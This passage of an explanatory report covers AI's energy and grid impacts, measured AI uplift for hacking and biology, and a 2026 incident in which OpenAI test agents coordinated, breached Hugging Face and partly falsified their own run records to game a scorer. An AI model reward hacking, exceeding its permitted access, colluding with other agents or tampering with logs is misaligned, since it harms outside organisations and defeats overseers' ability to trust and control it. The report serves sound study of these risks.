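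The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that emissions from data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would be about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

### A short prompt and a long task

Google's unusually detailed study, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about what a television uses in nine seconds. The researchers measured the power going into working machines and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh, idle spare machines used 0.02 Wh, and overhead such as cooling used 0.02 Wh. The total excludes energy used by training, the internet connection and the user's own device.

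If Elsworth and colleagues had counted only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, they would have got 0.10 Wh. The table therefore lists what each figure includes. Its last three rows come from Spencer and Singh, who used results from AI Energy Score, a project that tests open-weight models under standard conditions.

| Request | Energy | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | AI chips, other processors and memory, idle machines, overhead |
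| Average ChatGPT prompt | 0.34 Wh | not stated |
| Text reply, medium-sized open model | 0.05 Wh | AI chips only |
| Text reply, large open model | 0.31 Wh | AI chips only |
| Agent task with reasoning, medium-sized open model | 50 Wh | AI chips only |

The ChatGPT figure comes from a 2025 blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He did not explain how it was calculated, but it is close to independent estimates. All the figures for ordinary text are well under 1 Wh.

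An agent task with four to six calls to the model takes about 1,000 times as much energy as a text reply from the same model. Spencer and Singh calculated this from the number of tokens in the task, so it is only a rough estimate. They also say that a video can take hundreds to thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply, depending on its length and resolution, but they give no measurement in watt-hours.

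These heavy uses make the median a misleading guide to total consumption, which is the mean multiplied by the number of requests. In an invented example, nine out of ten requests take 0.24 Wh and the tenth, an agent task, takes 50 Wh. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 5.2 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort the mean, a sensible choice for describing a typical prompt.

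More recent studies have begun to measure agents directly. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working one step at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a system kept full of requests, partly because the AI chips sat idle while the agent ran its tools. A company that runs many agents on the same machines could avoid some of that waste. The study also found that extended thinking produced 21% to 75% more tokens per problem but hardly changed the energy per token.

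Agents also reread long histories of their own work. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub's coding agent in which the median request contained 68,000 tokens of context, compared with 750 to 1,050 for a chat. However, the system had already processed and stored about 63,000 of those tokens, so it had to process only 5,000 new ones. Without this storage, called caching, agents would use far more energy.

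The review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) concludes that the energy use of agents "remains largely unexplored" and suggests measuring energy per successful task. For example, an agent that used 100 Wh per attempt and succeeded half the time would use an average of 200 Wh per completed task. A more reliable model could therefore save energy even if it used somewhat more per attempt.

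### Why total use can rise as efficiency improves

Leaving training aside, total energy is the product of three numbers:

E = N × L × e

N is the number of requests, L the average number of tokens per request and e the average energy per token. In the invented example below, requests triple in a year while energy per token falls to a tenth. In the first case, all requests are still chats, but they are twice as long. In the second, 5% of requests become agent tasks that are 500 times as long as the old average, and the rest stay the same length.

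| | Requests | Tokens per request | Energy per token | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chats | × 3 | × 2 | ÷ 10 | × 0.6 |
| 5% agent tasks | × 3 | × 26 | ÷ 10 | × 7.8 |

The same gain in efficiency goes with a 40% fall in one case and a nearly eightfold rise in the other.

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models. They identify the model that serves the median prompt and use that model's average energy per prompt, so moving ordinary users to a smaller model would lower the figure even if the larger one used as much energy as before. Chips contribute much less, because the leading ones do 30% to 40% more work per watt each year.

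If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused centres used 1.5 times as much electricity, their total work must have risen about 15-fold. The big providers reported three times as many active users, so work per user would have risen about fivefold. This calculation is rough because the electricity includes training and the tenfold fall may apply mainly to simple tasks. If energy per task fell only fourfold on average, total work would have risen sixfold and work per user twofold.

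Chatbot prompts can't account for much of the 155 TWh total. Spencer and Singh suppose that people send 10 billion prompts a day, four times ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, and that each uses a generous 1 Wh. That comes to 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2% of the total. Ritchie considers training, video and business use, but thinks the most plausible explanation for the rest is AI built into search, advertising and social media. Companies don't publish the breakdown needed to check this, so a fall in energy per prompt is weak evidence about how the total will change.

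### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency may cause some of the growth in use. When a service needs less energy, it gets cheaper and people use more of it, which cancels part of the energy saving. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox if use grows so much that total energy consumption rises.

Suppose greater efficiency cuts both the energy and the price of a task by a factor f, and demand rises by a factor fᵏ, where k measures how strongly people respond to the price. Total energy then changes by a factor of

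fᵏ / f = fᵏ⁻¹

If energy per use falls by a factor of f and use grows by a factor of f^k, total energy rises only when k is greater than 1. For example, if f is 10 and k is 0.5, use roughly triples and total energy falls by about two-thirds. If k is 1.2 instead, use rises about 16-fold and total energy rises by about 60%.

A 15-fold rise in work after a tenfold fall in energy per unit of work would imply a k of about 1.2, but only if lower prices caused all the growth. Better models and new products also attract use, and people on free or flat-rate plans pay nothing extra for another prompt. Spencer and Singh say that efficiency gains are encouraging adoption, but don't estimate by how much.

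A better test of the rebound would be to cut the price of an unchanged model for some customers and compare the growth in their use with that of similar customers who didn't get the cut. The difference would be a fair estimate of the rebound. OpenAI's figures for its business customers can't provide this estimate, because its models improved while requests were rising.

When power is short, more efficient software may save no electricity, whatever the price, because operators who run every chip they can connect will use the same electricity to do more work. O'Neill and colleagues argue more generally that economic growth would probably outweigh any gain in efficiency. Their proposed resource caps would stop the rebound from pushing total use above a set limit, but would also limit useful work.

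### Strain on local grids

AI uses a small share of the world's electricity, but its effect can be much larger in places where data centres are concentrated. By Ritchie's figures, data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. A region with that much new demand may need power stations and transmission lines years before they can be ready.

Data centres can raise or lower electricity prices. For example, a hypothetical grid with fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sales of 10 TWh has to charge $100 per megawatt-hour to cover those costs. If data centres buy another 2 TWh using existing lines and power stations, the charge falls to $83. If supplying that extra power requires $400 million a year of new equipment and all customers share the cost, the charge rises to $117. The IEA expects the effect to depend on how much spare capacity a grid has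 and who pays for upgrades.

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired power stations. To keep the supply reliable, they have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and delivery can take about five years, so utilities that need turbines for other customers may also have to wait.

Water use likewise looks tiny per prompt but large at a single site. Google's median prompt uses 0.26 millilitres for cooling, or about five drops. At the company's average water use per unit of electricity, a site whose machines draw 100 megawatts would use about 2.8 million litres a day. That could be a serious burden in a dry region, although Google plans to use air cooling at new sites where water is scarce.

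### The Texas pause

By December 2024, large electricity users had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for about 63 gigawatts of power. By August 2026 they had asked for 474 gigawatts, about five times the grid's record demand. Data centres made up about 90% of that total. The amount requested had doubled roughly every seven months.

Much of that demand will never exist, because developers often apply for projects they don't build. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT sorted the requests in September and provisionally put 66 gigawatts in its top tier. It excluded projects totalling 302 gigawatts from its first group study. Treating the queue as a forecast would greatly overstate the growth in electricity use.

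On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid, and ERCOT paused approvals for those of 75 megawatts or more. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), the order covers every type of data centre, including cryptocurrency mines. On 21 September, Abbott halted environmental permits for data centres. The state resumed issuing permits in mid-November, but as of 28 November there was still no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause.

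The clearest result so far is more information. Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, reports that only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier state survey on water and power. Once a grid connection depended on answering, 95% of projects responded. But the public may see little of this information. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had said they would let ERCOT publish their answers.

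It is too early to tell whether the pause has reduced electricity use. The pause doesn't apply to places outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso, or to sites that generate all their own power, so some developers may turn to gas generators on site. Others may build in another state, which would protect Texas's grid without reducing the global total by much. The rules could soon become stricter, since Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor in January, has promised a moratorium.

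### Savings elsewhere

AI could also save energy in factories, buildings and power grids. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is roughly 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what it expects all data centres to use in 2030.

This is an estimate of what is possible if companies overcome the barriers to adoption, not a measurement of energy saved. The energy companies that the IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier, and fragmented data and old equipment are also obstacles. Many of the savings would come from software that monitors transformers or adjusts industrial processes. Such software doesn't necessarily require generative AI, so savings from it would do little to justify the electricity used to generate videos.

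AI can also lead people to use more energy, which offsets its savings. An earlier IEA analysis gives the example of people switching from public transport to self-driving cars. The agency also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, about as much as the potential saving. O'Neill and colleagues note that more than 80% of studies portray AI's environmental impact as positive, but that most of them look at specific applications and neglect such wider effects. Metered results from factories and grids before and after they adopted AI would be stronger evidence, especially if they included changes in output.

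## Help for hackers and for makers of biological weapons

How much AI helps hackers and would-be makers of biological weapons depends on how capable it is. Both kinds of misuse take skills that few people have, so progress at the frontier should matter more here than for sexual deepfakes, for which the apps of 2023 were already good enough. Attackers have used AI to break into real computer systems since at least 2025, but no biological attack is publicly known to have involved AI.

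### Uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with a model than with the tools available without it. Search engines, textbooks and free hacking software all existed before chatbots, so an answer that looks dangerous may add nothing to what the person could have found anyway. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety tests rarely make this comparison. In red-teaming, for example, testers try to get forbidden material out of a model and usually stop once they succeed, without finding out whether anyone could use the material. They define uplift as a ratio:

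U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

If 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 15% succeed with it, U is 1.5. If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite even if only one person succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has given people an ability they didn't have.

The ratio U depends heavily on who uses the model. In a hypothetical example, AI raises a novice's chance of breaking into a network from 1% to 20% and an expert's from 60% to 75%. U is 20 for the novice and 1.25 for the expert, although the expert is still far more likely to get in. The effect on total harm depends on how many novices and experts try.

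Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people with ordinary tools, people with AI, and AI alone. Testing AI alone shows whether the people using AI contributed anything or just passed on the model's work.

### How fast hacking skills have grown

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, mostly with the model working alone. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, so the improvement wasn't limited to one company.

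AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software, but at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate for growth since late 2024 was a doubling every 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons for software tasks double every 4.2 months, so hacking skills don't seem to be growing unusually fast compared with other programming skills.

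Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure to somewhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Experts had timed a little over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. AISI has also found models cheating in all its hacking evaluations.

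The doubling time also depends on how much computing the model may use. To keep results comparable, AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. At that steeper rate, a horizon that had doubled every 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months. Results with the larger budget better reflect what a well-funded attacker could do now, and as prices fall, poorer attackers will be able to afford it too.

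### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack usually takes many steps across several machines. To test AI models on such attacks, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI also built Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems, and in December 2026 it published results for a harder simulation, Zero Energy.

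| Simulated network | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
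| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later version of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones than the first. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. Errors add up over a long attack, so if any failed step ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts and at 98.4% to finish 60%.

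Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The cost of the same attack therefore fell by about 60% between two models released about eleven weeks apart.

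AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April but notes that the models' safeguards were off. The simulated network had no human defenders, real users or cloud services, and its software lacked the latest security updates. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A pass-or-fail result on one network is not enough to calculate a new doubling time.

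The lack of human defenders matters a great deal because each step gives defenders a chance to catch the attacker. If they had a 5% chance of stopping each of 32 steps, an attacker who made no mistakes would finish only 19% of the time. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

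Tests on real software and hardware also found a large improvement, though a less complete one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, 15% to 30% on medium ones and 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for AI.

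All these results describe AI working alone, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Someone with no hacking skill may achieve about as much with a model as the model does alone, since a model that can do the whole job can do it with little help. Experts who could already break into such a network would mainly save time and money.

### Attacks on real organisations

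In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as the first large-scale spying campaign run almost entirely by AI. According to *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview with the chair of the International AI Safety Report, the attackers were allegedly a group backed by the Chinese state. *The Offensive Frontier* also mentions reports from mid-August 2026 that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen Hamilton is an American defence contractor that sells cybersecurity services, and its report calls for faster development of AI for attack and defence, so it has an interest in describing the threat as large.

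By December 2026, separate AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, were down for days after an AI-powered hack.

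These cases are good evidence that attackers use AI and that some of the attacks do real damage, but they don't measure how much AI helped. State hackers broke into government networks long before they had language models, and might have broken into these anyway, perhaps later or with more effort. "AI-assisted" can also mean anything from a model that drafts a deceptive email to one that runs nearly the whole operation.

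If successful attacks had risen in step with AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, there would be almost six times as many after one year and about 34 times as many after two. An increase that large should be obvious in insurance claims and police reports, even though many victims don't report attacks. The known cases don't suggest such an increase, though a handful of prominent attacks can't rule out a smaller one. The NCSC issued its December warning in response to a test result, not a count of losses.

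Attacks could lag behind AI's capabilities. The longer hacking tasks that AI can now complete are only part of a crime. An attacker also has to find a way in, avoid the people watching the network and use what was stolen. Criminals may need months to adopt a new model, and the strongest models come with restrictions. If the delay is about a year, the attacks of 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2025, and forecasts of the next year's losses based on past losses will be too low.

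### Patches and restricted access

Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's security agent Aardvark, which searches code for flaws and proposes fixes, has found new ones in open-source software. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in an internal test, and that OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Anthropic gives security companies early access to its strongest hacking model through Project Glasswing. The news site CyberScoop reports that Palo Alto Networks has been testing Mythos as a partner since April.

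A newly found flaw remains useful to attackers until someone writes a fix and users install it. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix flaws in systems exposed to the internet within hours, not days, and to take offline any old systems they can't update or monitor. Finding flaws faster will help organisations that can follow this advice much more than those that can't.

Developers also limit who can use the strongest features. OpenAI sorts models by the danger they pose and adds precautions at each threshold. At the High level, a model could help with complex break-ins or develop ways to exploit unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra reached the higher Critical level, which Fortune describes as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight under the right conditions. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same rating, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de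 ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

OpenAI reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs try to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. Attackers can try more than once, although repeated attempts give OpenAI's monitoring more chances to detect them. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky and looks at more of the user's history.

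These measures lower the harm rate only while attackers lack an equally good model without restrictions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, hacked about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If hacking horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind has about a third to a half of the leading model's horizon.

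Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. One long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of either open model.

If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, an equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, would arrive between January and April 2027. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach such capability in 2027, according to Diario TI. AISI cautions, however, that open models might not match the unusually large advances that closed ones made in 2026. If defenders start at once, a lag of this size gives them useful time to find and fix the flaws that the new models expose, but it is far too short for replacing old systems across a government.

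### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Nobody can ethically test whether AI helps people make a biological weapon, so researchers use safe tasks that need similar skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual filters against dangerous answers, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked in a laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance, on tasks that mimic the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

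The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That gives a U of 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting people's chances by about three-quarters to multiplying them by 2.6. Three more successes in the AI group would have raised U to 1.38.

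Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance of any positive effect at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one. But for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers recorded, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group, which also suggests a modest benefit.

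Experts and experienced forecasters had expected a much larger effect, predicting that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it, a U of 2.25. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a skill that is hard to describe. The models also often made mistakes on one of the core tasks, and a novice can't easily recognise a wrong answer.

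AISI found much larger uplift in a different task. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The difference may be partly because models are good at producing text such as plans, while Hong and colleagues tested hands-on work. The time people had may also explain part of it. Suppose 10% of people can write a workable plan quickly without AI and 50% can with it, so U is 5. If 60% could succeed without AI after several weeks of searching, U could be at most 1.67, because no more than 100% can succeed with AI.

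AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but that alone isn't evidence that AI helped them. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55% of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 69% of those with it, although the researchers had expected the task to be difficult for beginners.

### Newer models and more skilled users

A trial can find "no significant difference" even when there is a real one. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing the core sequence. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a stricter test, in which researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be worrying and then check whether the data rule it out. If that limit is a U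 of 5, the combined estimate for a typical task probably rules it out for the models and people tested, which is the trial's most reassuring result.

This result may not apply to the models of 2026. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the study. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that misled participants, and people have had another year to learn to use AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

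But better test scores wouldn't prove that uplift has grown. The models in the trial already did very well on biology tests but helped novices only a little. AISI says that leading models far surpass people with doctorates on its biology questions, but that knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory help an experienced researcher can give. A lack of practical skill could remain the main barrier for novices even if the models answered every question correctly.

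AI may be more useful to people who already have that skill. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a trained biologist can ask precise questions and discard bad answers, so the same model could be useful to an expert even if it does little for a beginner. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, so its assessment deserves less confidence than a randomised trial with experts would.

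Developers also define their thresholds differently. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to track "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices and Anthropic's commitment to identify models that "significantly help" individuals. Each company chooses its own tasks and standards, so two models could pose the same risk even if only one crosses its developer's threshold.

Any trial's results will lag behind model releases. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. That would be quicker, but it depends on a stable link between scores and uplift, which Hong and colleagues' results give reason to doubt for laboratory work.

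### Why a trend in small harms can't predict a catastrophe

The absence of AI-assisted biological attacks so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT has been public for about four years. Even if the chance of such an attack had been 50% every year, there would have been about a 6% chance of seeing none. By the usual 95% standard, four years without an attack rule out only yearly probabilities above about 53%. The true figure is surely far lower, but the reason to think so is that such attacks are hard to carry out, not that four years have passed without one.

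The number of attacks a year to expect is

A = M × c × U

where M is the number of people who would try, c is each one's yearly chance of success without AI and U is the uplift. In an invented example, 100 people would try and each has a chance of 1 in 100,000. Without uplift, that makes one attack every thousand years on average. With a U of 5, it makes one every 200 years. If such an attack would kill a million people, the expected toll rises from 1,000 deaths a year to 5,000. Yet the chance of a decade with no attack falls only from 99% to 95%, so ten quiet years would look much the same in both cases.

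The number of small harms doesn't show how likely large ones are, because the two have different causes. The number of fake images or false citations in a year depends on how many people use AI and how carefully they use it. It doesn't measure how many people want to cause a pandemic, or whether they could do the laboratory work. Even within hacking, a steady number of thefts wouldn't show the chance of an attack that cut off power to a whole region.

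In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments assess such risks using modelling, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harms. They add that experts disagree about how likely the most severe harms are. Trials like Hong and colleagues' can narrow the range for U, and security services may know something about M. The estimate of A, the expected number of attacks, would still be very uncertain, because an error in any one factor changes it by the same proportion. If the estimate of c is ten times too low, the estimate of A will be too.

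## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone ordering an attack. A forecast based on the number of people who would try, like the one for biological attacks, would have put the probability at zero. The agents still had to be good at hacking, the skill OpenAI was testing at the time.

### The test and the message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

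Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

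Many of these agents had tasks that couldn't be done. According to OpenAI's incident report, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but were 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Impossible tasks may not be the only reason agents joined the board, because agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join. An agent with an unsolvable task also has more reason to use its whole budget.

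At most 6% of the agents found the board, if OpenAI launched 20,000 or more. But over 90% of the 533 agents active there before the attack joined in. The harm equation treats harmful uses as separate events that add up, which is a poor description of agents that share what they find. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a particular weakness, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but among 700 independent agents at least one will succeed about half the time, and then all 700 can use the discovery. Copies of the same model aren't fully independent, so the true odds would be lower. Even so, METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar skill probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran.

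### Discovery and damage

Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 12 May, an agent in a training run was missing a file and posted a request for others to upload it. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around then. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI investigated, fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

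On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 parts of the company's production system, gained administrator-level access to connected systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and changed one private repository, although the change never reached Hugging Face's products. Many agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, and METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

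Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had told the police about the attack. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which set off an alarm on 19 July and led OpenAI's investigators to the Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it had ended.

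The known damage is mainly exposed secrets and lost working time. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) describes a later lawsuit against OpenAI, in which California alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. A malicious attacker could have done far more damage with the same access, because developers worldwide download models and data from Hugging Face.

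### What the agents were after

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to work out the flags without using the intended flaws. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject flags obtained that way, so they looked for information that would help them fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had, without attacking Hugging Face.

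In OpenAI's simpler account, the agents went looking for solutions to copy. Both accounts describe reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. Storing the answers more securely would address the problem OpenAI describes, but not the one METR describes. METR's account is more detailed and rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. However, the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may have been too charitable.

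Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to hurt Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But it would be misleading to call the attack an accident. The agents wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task, and they went ahead because it might help the group. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. METR found only small tests of such tampering, and the reasoning it read was about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people.

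### Other break-ins and faulty tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during hacking tests dating back to April. In one case, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, and an agent in a misconfigured test can attack a real company while following its instructions. These cases are therefore better evidence of careless testing than of the models' tendencies.

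By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The company admitted that it hadn't always applied the right restrictions, so not every warning means that an agent broke through controls. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and that Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found.

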